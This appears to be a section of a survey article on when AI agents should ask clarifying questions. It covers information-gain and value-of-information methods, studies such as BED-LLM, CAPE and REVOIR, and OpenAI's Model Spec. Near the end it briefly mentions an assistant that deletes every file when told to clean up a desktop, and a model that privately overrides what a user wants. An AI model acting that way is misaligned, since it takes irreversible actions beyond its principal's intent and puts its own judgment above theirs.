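H(θ) = − Σ P(θ) × log₂ P(θ)

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain of the intent, and highest when every intent is equally likely. Suppose a principal asks for a weekly report and is equally likely to want any of four versions: short with charts, short without charts, long with charts, or long without charts. Each has a probability of 1/4, so the entropy is 2 bits.

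The expected information gain of a question q is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(answer | q) × H(θ | q, answer)

The agent could ask, "Should the report be short or long?" Either answer leaves two equally likely profiles, which reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1, so the question gains 1 bit. It could also ask, "Do you want a short report with charts?" A yes has a probability of 1/4 and leaves no uncertainty. A no has a probability of 3/4 and leaves three equally likely profiles, with an entropy of about 1.58 bits. On average, about 1.19 bits remain, so this question gains about 0.81 bits.

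People also misread questions or answer carelessly. Suppose the principal gives the wrong answer to the short-or-long question 10% of the time. After the answer "short", each short profile has probability 0.45 and each long one 0.05. The remaining entropy is 1.47 bits, so the even split now gains only 0.53 bits.

| Question | Errors in the answer | Average entropy left | Expected information gain |
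|---|---|---|---|
| Short or long? (splits the profiles 2/2) | None | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Short with charts? (splits them 1/3) | None | 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Short or long? (splits them 2/2) | 10% | 1.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The agent can also calculate the same quantity from the answers, as the entropy of the answer minus the average entropy the answer would still have if the agent already knew the intent. In the last row, the answer has an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.47 bits come from the principal's mistakes, so the quantity is 0.53 bits. This version is often easier to use, because a question may have only two possible answers while there are too many possible intents to list. Both versions count all uncertainty equally, including uncertainty that makes no difference to what the agent should do, so they can favour the wrong question.

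### GATE: interviews by a language model

Li and colleagues ran the first large test of such interviews with a language model. Their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), doesn't calculate information gain. It simply prompts GPT-4 to ask the most informative question it can, given the conversation so far. The researchers tried three kinds of question:

- Examples to judge, such as whether the person would read an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine"
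- Yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"
- Open-ended questions, such as what the person's hobbies are and why they enjoy them

The 388 participants each spent up to five minutes on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some answered GPT-4's questions, while others wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. For the articles, two other groups labelled existing examples, which the researchers picked either at random or to cover a range of topics. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgements from the participants' earlier responses.

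The main measure was how much probability GPT-4 assigned to the person's actual answer. Interviews did better than written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewards learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions on every subject, although the study had too few participants to establish this for the moral questions. Open-ended questions about articles did significantly better than labelled examples.

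Participants generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no. Li and colleagues also saw no sign that the interviews had shifted people's preferences.

For email addresses, the written descriptions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. The difference may be noise, but some participants had described rules that they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Asking someone to judge an example can expose such an exception before the agent relies on the rule. Questions about examples were also the only kind that significantly improved predictions about email addresses compared with no interview.

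### OPEN: a Bayesian model picks the questions

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) uses a Bayesian model, instead of GPT-4's own judgment, to choose informative questions. Its system, OPEN, has GPT-4 list ten features of news articles that might matter to readers, such as whether an article discusses science, and rank them by likely importance. The Bayesian model then learns how much weight the person gives to each feature.

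An article's score is the sum of the weights of its features. The probability that someone prefers article a to article b depends on the difference between the scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of a − score of b))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of one point raises it to 73%, and a difference of three points to 95%. This allows for people sometimes choosing the article they like less.

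Each question compares two options with two features each. Ten features give 45 such options and 990 pairs, so the model can calculate the expected information gain of every pair and choose the one with the highest. GPT-4 turns that pair into an ordinary question and writes an example article for each option. The model represents its belief as a large sample of possible sets of weights. After each answer, it gives more importance to the sets that made that answer likely and draws a new sample around them.

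About 40 people took part in each condition. They answered questions for five minutes, then chose between real *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. Handa and colleagues varied which system chose the questions and which made the predictions, so they could measure each part separately. The Bayesian model predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did when both used the same conversation, with questions chosen by OPEN. OPEN's comparisons were also more useful to the Bayesian model than those GPT-4 chose.

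The language model was necessary too, because participants who had to interpret the raw lists of features gave much less useful answers, and one reported being "thoroughly confused". OPEN limits the interview to comparisons, but when GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions worked far better than either kind of comparison. The complete OPEN system still did best because its way of making predictions more than made up for the narrower questions.

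The study also supports the case for interviewing people. Participants ranked the ten features by importance, but these rankings predicted their choices poorly. Someone may know that they prefer science to politics but be unable to say how much more it matters to them, and their choice between two mixed articles depends on the strength of that preference.

### Choosing questions without a fixed list

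OPEN can only learn about features on its list. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, apply the same principle to intents that a language model describes in its own words. "BED" stands for Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics from which expected information gain comes. Before each question, the system goes through four steps:

1. The language model writes a varied list of possible intents.
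2. It checks each one against every earlier answer and discards those that would have made an answer unlikely. The rest count as equally likely.
3. It writes several candidate questions and estimates how likely each answer would be under each remaining intent.
4. The system calculates the expected information gain of each question and asks the one with the highest.

The checking matters because language models often lose track of what they have learned. In a game about famous people, GPT-4o-mini learned that the person was a man but still listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks as candidates.

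The calculation also filters out questions that only appear informative. In the paper's example, the system has learned that the person is a man born in the 20th century. Asking whether he is European gains 0.80 bits. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal gains only 0.01 bits, because the answer, though almost as hard to predict, would still be hard to predict if the system knew who he was. Similarly, an interviewer trying to learn about someone's taste in films could waste a question by asking about ice cream.

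Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on Twenty Questions with six language models and 300 targets, divided into animals, celebrities and things. It identified the target more often than plain prompting in every case, by 37.4 percentage points on average. The results for GPT-4o show how much each part contributed:

| Method, using GPT-4o | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to ask informative questions | 45% | 45% | 34% |
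| BED-LLM without checking against earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| BED-LLM, but the language model picks the question | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| BED-LLM, but picks the least predictable answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Full BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

All six models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the gap over plain prompting may now be smaller. Twenty Questions also suits the method, because most questions have clear answers. The second test was closer to learning a real principal's preferences. The researchers turned the film ratings of 200 people into written profiles. A simulated user with each profile answered five multiple-choice questions, then rated ten films that the system recommended. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from plain prompting, but the advantage was smaller than in Twenty Questions. Picking the question with the least predictable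 answer brought no improvement.

With these calculations, one of the larger models took about two and a half hours to play all 100 animal games, compared with 26 minutes with plain prompting. Training a language model to imitate a Bayesian interviewer could avoid the calculations during the conversation. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a model this way, but the skill did not carry over to tasks left out of training.

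### Using what other people want

BED-LLM starts each interview without data about other people. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such data to interview new users, about whom the system has no history. In the paper's example, a physical therapist and a patient both ask how to treat lower back pain. The therapist wants anatomical detail and clinical evidence, and the patient wants simple advice, but neither is likely to say so in the request.

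The CAPE system first learns from complete preference profiles which preferences tend to go together. For instance, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. It then asks a new user about one criterion at a time, such as humour or formal definitions, and uses Bayes' rule to update its estimates for all the others. It chooses each criterion based on either how uncertain it is about that preference or how much the answer should reveal about the user's preferences overall. After five questions, it predicts the full profile and passes it to GPT-4.1, which writes the response.

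In one conversation, CAPE asked two simulated users whether they wanted a conversational tone. The first did, so CAPE asked about humour next, while the second was strongly against it, so CAPE asked about formal definitions. With five questions per user, it found all three preferences that each user cared about. An 8-billion-parameter language model trained with reinforcement learning asked both users the same questions and found one preference for the first user and none for the second.

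The researchers compared the systems on questions from four subjects. A generic answer scores 0%, and an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences scores 100%:

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model prompted to ask | 22.3% | 29.1% | 31.4% | 18.2% |
| Language model trained with reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% |
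| No questions, average preferences assumed | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% |
| CAPE | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% |

CAPE's belief model has only about 12,000 parameters, but it did better than the trained language model because it learned from each preference in a profile separately. The language model received one score at the end of each conversation and had to infer which questions had helped. To match CAPE's results, it needed 2.5 times as many questions in mathematics and seven times as many in medicine. In the other two subjects, it scored lower after 15 questions than CAPE did after one. The comparison with the prompted model is less fair, because that model had no data about other people's preferences.

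All of these users were simulated, and their preferences may have been steadier and their answers more consistent than those of real people. Li and colleagues had found that GPT-4 could imitate people's answers well on articles and email addresses, but not on moral questions. CAPE's users also rated criteria from a prepared list, so the results don't show how well CAPE would handle free conversation.

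### When an interview adds little

An interview helps only if people want different things and the agent can't already predict what this person wants. To check how much people differed, Li and colleagues calculated the entropy of participants' answers to each test question. The average was 0.77 bits, slightly less than for a question that divides people three to one. So there was something to learn overall, but on many questions people hardly disagreed.

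CAPE's results strengthen the objection. Assuming average preferences and asking nothing scored between 72% and 82%, and asking five questions added only 4 to 6 percentage points. In three of the four subjects, asking nothing also did better than the interviewer trained with reinforcement learning. Five carefully chosen questions worked about as well as six random ones, so choosing them carefully made little difference. Most of CAPE's advantage over asking nothing came from the correlations between preferences, which let it infer much more from each answer. When Bose and colleagues removed the correlations, further questions barely improved on assuming average preferences.

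A bad interview can lead an agent to a worse answer than it would have given without one. Bose and colleagues cite a large evaluation of leading models in which 29% of attempts to elicit preferences produced answers that fitted the user less well than a generic answer.

Computing the average requires data about other users, however. The researchers had complete profiles for 50 simulated users on each problem, but a new product or an unusual task would have nothing comparable. An average that serves most people well can also fail the physical therapist. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026), which studies web agents that help the same person with many tasks, found that asking questions helped more when users had combinations of preferences that were absent from training. Compared with asking nothing, asking raised the agent's score by 0.531 for these users and by 0.400 for more typical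 ones, after subtracting a penalty for the questions.

An agent can also decide during the interview whether to continue. *VISTA* (2026) chooses survey questions by how much they should reveal about the answers it must later predict, and stops early when further answers would add little. Someone with typical preferences could have a shorter interview than someone whose answers remain hard to predict.

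Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, suggest that an agent's questions should be relevant to the current task, and that it should use the evidence it already has to decide what is left to ask. They point out that nobody would be happy with a household robot that had to learn how they want their walls painted before it would bake a cake. In one of their examples, Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually chosen cheaper ones, so the assistant should ask how she wants to balance time and money before it books. If her words and past choices pointed to the same flight, it could skip the question.

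A question that is irrelevant to the current task can still be useful for a later one. The agent in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* may ask about someone's seat preference while booking their hotel, because they may need a flight next. It has no reason to ask about their favourite colour, since none of its tasks depends on the answer.

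## Asking only when the answer is worth its cost

In decision theory, an agent should ask a question only if the answer could lead to a better action and the average improvement outweighs the trouble the question causes. That average improvement, before subtracting the trouble, is the question's value of information. Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford University, set out the theory in 1966. He objected that measures of information based only on probabilities leave out what is at stake.

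For a question q, the value of information is:

VoI(q) = Σ P(answer | q) × V(belief after the answer) − V(current belief)

V is the average outcome of the best action the agent could take with a given belief. The agent should ask question q when its value of information, VoI(q), is greater than the cost of asking.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the report contains salary figures, and the possible outcomes have these values:

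| Agent's action | Principal meant the core team | Principal meant the department |
|---|---|---|
| Send to the core team | 10 | 6 |
| Send to the department | −40 | 10 |

Showing salaries to the whole department is a large mistake, while leaving people out of the report's recipients is a small one because the agent can forward it to them later.

If the agent gives the core team a probability of 0.7, sending the report to the core team is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. With a perfect answer it would always get 10, so the answer is worth 1.2. If the probability is 0.3 instead, the core team is still the safer choice, but sending the report there is worth only 7.2, so the answer is worth 2.8. The agent may also be unsure which of two file formats the principal prefers, and choosing the wrong one loses 0.2.

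| Question | Probabilities | Uncertainty | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which recipients? | Core team 0.7, department 0.3 | 0.88 bits | 1.2 |
| Which recipients? | Core team 0.3, department 0.7 | 0.88 bits | 2.8 |
| Which file format? | 0.5 each | 1 bit | 0.1 |

An agent that chooses questions by expected information gain would ask about the file format first. If every question costs the principal 2, an agent that weighs the value of an answer against that cost would never ask about the format, and would ask about the recipients only when it leans towards the department.

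Asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed level doesn't work either. With these payoffs, the answer is worth most, about 3.7, when the agent is 93% sure that the principal meant the department. Its uncertainty is then only 0.38 bits, but the two actions have the same expected payoff and one of them could go badly wrong. An agent that asked only when it was less than 90% sure would not ask in this case. It would ask when it was 70% sure that the principal meant the core team, even though asking would then lower its expected payoff.

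Unreliable answers are worth less. Suppose the principal misreads the question and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. When the agent leans towards the department, the value of asking falls from 2.8 to about 1.0. When it leans towards the core team, the value falls from 1.2 to zero, because it would send the report to the core team whatever the principal said. Even after hearing "the department", it would be only 79% sure, and it needs to be about 93% sure before that option is the better choice.

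### Why free information can't hurt

The expected value of an answer can be zero, but for a single decision-maker it can't be negative. The agent can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway, which on average is worth exactly as much as before. Changing its choice in response to the answer can only improve on that average. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this for an agent that updates its belief by Bayes' rule, predicts the possible answers with the right probabilities, and has the same actions available before and after asking. The proof also requires that asking change only what the agent knows, so it doesn't apply if being asked changes what the principal wants.

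A language agent doesn't fully meet these conditions, because it writes new candidate actions after each answer and may fail to write a good one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that writing several candidates makes this failure less likely. If each candidate independently has at least a 50% chance of being close to the best, the chance that all five in a set of five miss is at most about 3%. Asking still helps if the answer is worth more than the expected loss from such misses.

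### Act, ask or stay quiet

An assistant that offers help unprompted has to choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gave a rule for making this choice. The rule guided LookOut, a program that Microsoft Research built for the email and calendar software Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to schedule an appointment or see the calendar. It learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

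The rule needs a value for each option in two cases, one where the user wants the service and one where they don't. Suppose the values are as follows:

| LookOut's choice | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Create the appointment | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Stay quiet | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected value of creating one is p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 0.2, and the values of the other options are calculated the same way. With these numbers, staying quiet is best when p is below 29%, asking is best from 29% to 86%, and creating the appointment is best above 86%. The program only has to compare its estimate of p with two thresholds, which LookOut's users could also set directly.

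The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted question might be worth 0.6 instead of 0.8. The range in which LookOut should ask then shrinks to between 44% and 80%, so it stays quiet in some cases where it would have asked and acts without asking in others. In Horvitz's other examples, the threshold for acting is lower when the screen is large, because an unwanted calendar window does less harm, and when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if the program fails to help.

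LookOut had other ways to limit the trouble caused by a wrong guess. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Because users wanted time to read a message first, it also waited before offering help, and it waited longer for longer messages. If a user ignored its question, it displayed an apology and disappeared.

Horvitz's rule requires someone to supply a number for the value of asking. The value-of-information formula calculates that number from what the agent would do after each answer, so the agent can also use it to compare questions.

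### How people decide whether to ask

People seem to follow a rough version of this logic. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 participants scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender could safely list everything, list only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or ask what the customer felt like. When participants had no hint about the customer's taste, they tended to list all the drinks if there were only four. They asked more often if there were eight, when listing them all was more tedious.

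In a second experiment, 120 participants rated how likely they were to respond in various ways to a request. In one scenario, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Opening the wrong cabinet does no harm, but in other scenarios a mistake was serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated themselves about 20 points more likely to ask for clarification when there were two possible actions than when there was one. A third possibility made no further difference. Serious consequences raised the rating by only about 4.5 points.

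Tsvilodub and colleagues explain people's decisions to ask by expected regret, which is how much worse they would do on average by acting now than by acting with full information. This equals the value of a perfect answer. Their first experiment fits this account well. In the second, adding a third cabinet should have made asking more valuable by this account, because a guess was more likely to be wrong. Participants became more reluctant to act, but no more inclined to ask. People may use a simpler rule, asking whenever they notice more than one possibility and adjusting a little for the stakes.

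### REVOIR, step by step

To make these calculations for requests in ordinary language, an agent has to estimate every quantity in the formula. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a system, REVOIR, that does this with a language model and needs no training. When it answers ambiguous questions, it goes through these steps at each turn:

1. The language model proposes five intents and weights them by how well they fit the conversation.
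2. It writes five candidate questions. For each question, it simulates the reply that a user with each intent would give.
3. After each simulated reply, it updates the weights, writes the response it would then give, and scores that response against the possible intents.
4. It also writes the response it would give now and scores it in the same way.

The system then compares two totals:

V(ask) = average value of acting after the reply − cost of the question − cost of the reply

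V(act) = average reward of acting now − cost of the action + average value of a correction

The agent asks only if V(ask) is higher than V(act). The last term of V(act) is zero if the conversation ends once the agent has acted. Otherwise, it accounts for the chance that the user will object, what the agent could achieve on a second attempt, and how much the correction would burden the user. REVOIR assumes that an objection is more likely when none of its candidate intents has a high weight.

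The penalty for asking depends on word budgets. A user might be willing to read 100 words and write 50 per message. Messages within budget carry no penalty, but beyond that it rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the budget. Since a perfect response also earns 1, a question twice as long as the reading budget can never produce a net gain.

### Answering ambiguous questions

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 questions whose answers depend on what the person asking means. "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" could refer to the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or a television version. A simulated user was given the intended meaning, and a language model scored the final answer from 0 to 1.

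To isolate the effect of considering consequences, the researchers also built a version of REVOIR that rewards certainty for its own sake. It replaces the task reward with the logarithm of the probability assigned to the intent so that, without costs, the benefit of asking equals the expected information gain. They also compared REVOIR with ReAct, a common prompting method in which a model reasons in writing before each step but doesn't calculate value or cost.

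The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. REVOIR and the information-gain version both allowed the agent 200 words and the user 100.

| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions plus corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 3.3 | 0.451 | 5.0 | 0.493 |
| Asks until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
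| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Information gain | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| REVOIR | 4.0 | 0.544 | 3.1 | 0.562 |
| Sees the correct answer and rephrases it | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR's advantage here is mostly that it bothers the user less. Without corrections, it scored about the same as ReAct and asked about as often. With corrections, the information-gain version scored slightly higher than REVOIR but needed more than twice as many questions and corrections. REVOIR asked fewer questions when it knew the user could correct it, while the other methods asked more. REVOIR's calculations also take more computing time. A conversation used 11,000 to 22,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), compared with 2,600 for ReAct.

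On two stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR gave more accurate answers than ReAct. The researchers also varied how much GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before responding. When reasoning was set above "low", it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that these models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the question.

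Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, when allowed to reason, did better by answering at once than with any of the methods that could ask. For the question about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions. This exposed a weakness in the test, because the scoring didn't penalise length and so favoured answers that covered every interpretation. A list is often a sensible alternative to a question, but only when the agent's output is information. It doesn't help an agent decide which team should receive a confidential report, since the agent can't send it to all of them.

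### Cooking for someone with unstated preferences

In the second test, ADAPT, an agent has to carry out cooking tasks in a simulated household with more than 230 objects. A request might be to prepare an omelette for breakfast, and the user's hidden preferences might include non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the result satisfies. All methods used Llama-3.1-70B, and these results are for users whose preferences were not in any training data or examples:

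| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| STaR-GATE, fine-tuned to ask | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO, fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows all the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 13 percentage points more preferences than the better fine-tuned agent and asked about a fifth as many questions, even though it had to ask everything before it started cooking and the other agents could ask as they went along. But those agents had no reason to limit their questions, because their designers hadn't penalised asking. The researchers also took the other agents' results from an earlier study instead of running the agents again.

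The rule for deciding when to ask explains only part of the result. Using the same rule and no examples, REVOIR did well when it kept a separate probability for each preference, such as whether the user wants non-dairy milk. When it guessed at complete sets of preferences, it satisfied between 33% and 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct. To judge what an answer is worth, an agent needs a good idea of what the person might want.

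### Looking one step ahead

REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only together. Boutilier's model avoids this problem by planning whole sequences. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the principal meant the core team. It can't reach the principal, but it could ask two colleagues who heard the request, each of whom is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. As with the principal who misreads the question, one answer can't change the agent's decision, so asking either colleague alone is worth nothing. But if both say "the department", the agent becomes 97% sure and should send the report there. Asking both is worth about 0.6 on average, but an agent that looks only one step ahead would ask neither.

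Something similar may have happened on ADAPT. Each question lowered the score by only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference earns 1. REVOIR still stopped after about two questions and scored almost ten points below the agent that knew every preference. Either it estimated that no single further question would improve the meal, or it did not generate one that would.

REVOIR's simulated replies are another possible source of error, because real users may answer differently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with a simulated user who dismissed a fifth of the requests for clarification, for example by telling the agent to go with its best guess. REVOIR didn't account for such replies, but it still gave the most accurate answers when corrections weren't allowed. When they were allowed, its accuracy was the best or within 0.004 of the best. ReAct's accuracy fell as dismissals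 became more common.

No real users took part in either experiment. The human annotators who checked the simulated user on CondAmbigQA would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. Real people may therefore be easier to satisfy than the simulated user, which would make some of the questions and corrections unnecessary.

### Putting a price on questions

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version of the same method, in which every question has the same cost. A language model gives a probability for each possible intent and simulates replies to multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. The agent asks the most valuable question as long as its value exceeds the cost.

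The researchers tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, choosing flights and online shopping. A correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal, so the agent kept asking about symptoms for several rounds after an agent with a confidence threshold would have stopped. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and cost, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives to each setting.

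It did worse when questions were expensive. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the combined animal and diagnosis tasks, after subtracting the cost of the questions:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (asks nothing) |

An agent with accurate estimates shouldn't, on average, do worse than one that asks nothing, because it can always choose not to ask. The result of −0.96 suggests that the model overestimated the value of its questions. Such errors matter little when the penalty for asking is small. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' stated probabilities matched how often they were right reasonably well for animals but less well for diagnoses, where the stakes were highest.

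Dong and colleagues describe the method as parameter-free because it has no confidence threshold to tune, but someone still has to decide how heavily to penalize a question and how much to value each outcome. These numbers are easier to discuss than a threshold, because a principal can say that a wrong recipient would be far worse than an interruption. Using the same penalty for every question is still crude. Dong and colleagues chose it for simplicity and leave it to user studies to measure how much of a burden questions really are.

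### A user who becomes clearer over time

Both systems assume that the user knows what they want from the start. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) models a user who begins with a vague idea and becomes more specific during the conversation. Someone who will eventually buy a toy excavator might start by saying they need something to keep a child busy. The hidden state consists of the task and how far the user has got in expressing it. The assistant sees only the conversation, and each turn it either replies or commits to a task. The task never changes, so the model still doesn't cover people who change their minds.

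The researchers tested 14 language models on shopping, professional work and command-line tasks. After each turn, the model ranked 15 candidate tasks in a separate conversation by how likely each was to be the correct one. The reward rises as the correct task moves up the final ranking, and falls by 0.02 per turn. Moving the correct task up one place adds about 0.11, so an extra turn raises the reward overall if it moves that task up by at least a fifth of a place on average.

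The models started from vague requests and put the correct task first 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in command-line tasks. People in the assistant's role managed 48%, although the best model reached 61% on the command-line tasks. Dai and colleagues ran the models with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. More reasoning might have helped, but in the tests of REVOIR it made models ask less.

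Each model tended to stop after a similar number of turns whatever the task. GPT-5.4 committed after one or two turns in all three settings, while Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, took between six and nine. An agent that weighed the benefit of each question against the burden of asking it would probably vary more, since a vague shopping request and a vague programming request leave different things to find out. Taking more turns didn't help much by itself, as Qwen3.5-9B identified the right product only 16% of the time.

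## Acting on the best guess and accepting corrections

An agent can also do what its principal most likely wants, show the result, and fix whatever the principal objects to. REVOIR allows for this, and it asked fewer questions when it accounted for the user's ability to correct it. One view is that agents should normally act first and ask questions only in exceptional cases.

The agent could look up the answers to many questions itself, and a principal who has to answer them is doing the agent's work.

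Principals can't answer some other questions well until they see a result. The manager with the Henderson account got closer to knowing what to ask for by rejecting a risk analysis. When the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study rewrote a query after seeing an answer, they usually added something they had left out. People often find it easier to react to a draft than to describe what they want in advance.

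An agent can also learn more from a correction than from an answer. If the agent asks "Core team or department?", the reply settles one point that the agent already knew was open. If it shows the principal a finished email, the principal might reply "take out the salary table and copy in finance", which settles two points the agent hadn't thought to raise.

The agent can also learn from what the principal doesn't correct. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its report is too long for the principal, and that the principal would say so 70% of the time if it were. If the principal corrects the recipients but doesn't mention the length, the agent can use Bayes' rule to lower that 20% to 0.06 ÷ 0.86, or about 7%. This holds only if the principal read the report.

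A correction often doesn't explain the reason behind it. A principal who tells an agent not to send a report to the whole department may object to sharing the salary figures, or may think the report isn't finished. If the agent applies the correction to all future reports, it could get the next one wrong, so it may still need to ask for the reason.

### When a correction costs less than a question

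Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the principal meant the core team, and sends the report there. If the principal meant the department, they write back and the agent forwards it. A correct first guess is worth 10, and a wrong one is worth 9 because the principal has the trouble of correcting the agent. Acting first is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7 on average.

Asking first always gets the report to the right people, but the principal has to answer every time. If a question costs 0.5, asking is worth 9.5 and the agent should act. If a question costs 0.2, asking is worth 9.8 and the agent should ask. Acting first is better whenever:

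probability of a wrong guess × cost of a correction < cost of a question

Here the left side is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. If the agent looked through old emails and became 90% sure, the left side would fall to 0.1, and even a question with a penalty of 0.2 would no longer be worth asking.

The calculation assumes that the principal notices every mistake. When they miss one, the department never gets the report and the outcome is worth only 6. If asking a question subtracts 0.5 from the value, acting first is better only when the principal catches more than about 78% of mistakes. The principal is more likely to catch a mistake if the agent states its assumption where they will see it, for example by reporting "Sent to the core team only".

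### When the action can't be undone

Sending the report to the department by mistake is different, because no correction can make people forget their colleagues' salaries. The outcome stays at −40 however quickly the principal objects. The table compares the average value of each choice when the agent leans towards the core team and when it leans towards the department:

| Agent's choice | 70% sure of the core team | 70% sure of the department |
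|---|---|---|
| Send to the core team, accept a correction | 9.7 | 9.3 |
| Send to the department, accept a correction | −25 | −5 |
| Ask first, at a cost of 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Ask first, at a cost of 0.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

When the agent's best guess is that the principal wants the report sent to the department, acting on that guess is the worst choice. The agent would have to be more than 99% sure for sending it there to be better than asking a question with a penalty of 0.5.

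Sending the report to the core team is worth almost as much as asking, even though the agent thinks it is probably the wrong group, because that mistake is easy to fix. If the penalty for asking were above 0.7, perhaps because the principal was in a meeting, sending to the core team first would be the best choice. An agent that acts first can therefore limit the risk by taking steps that leave other options open, such as saving a draft.

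Most agent actions seem to be repairable. Of nearly a million agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its public API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Claude judged each action without seeing the whole task. Almost half the sample was software engineering, where a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. The share could be higher for an office agent whose main job is to send messages. Even at 0.8%, a job of 125 actions would include one irreversible action on average.

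### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), its published instructions on how its models should behave, includes an example of a misunderstood task in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI tells its models to "reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This resembles the value-of-information rule. OpenAI also asks for extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

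The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists "faithfulness to human intent" first among five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what people want.

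*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version of the spec with an earlier one. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover every reading if it can. It should check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. OpenAI warns against following instructions only literally, and against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For instance, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision.

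The new version also weakens the requirement to control side effects, changing it from a root-level rule to a user-level default that users can now override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little difference in practice, since users could already authorise many side effects.

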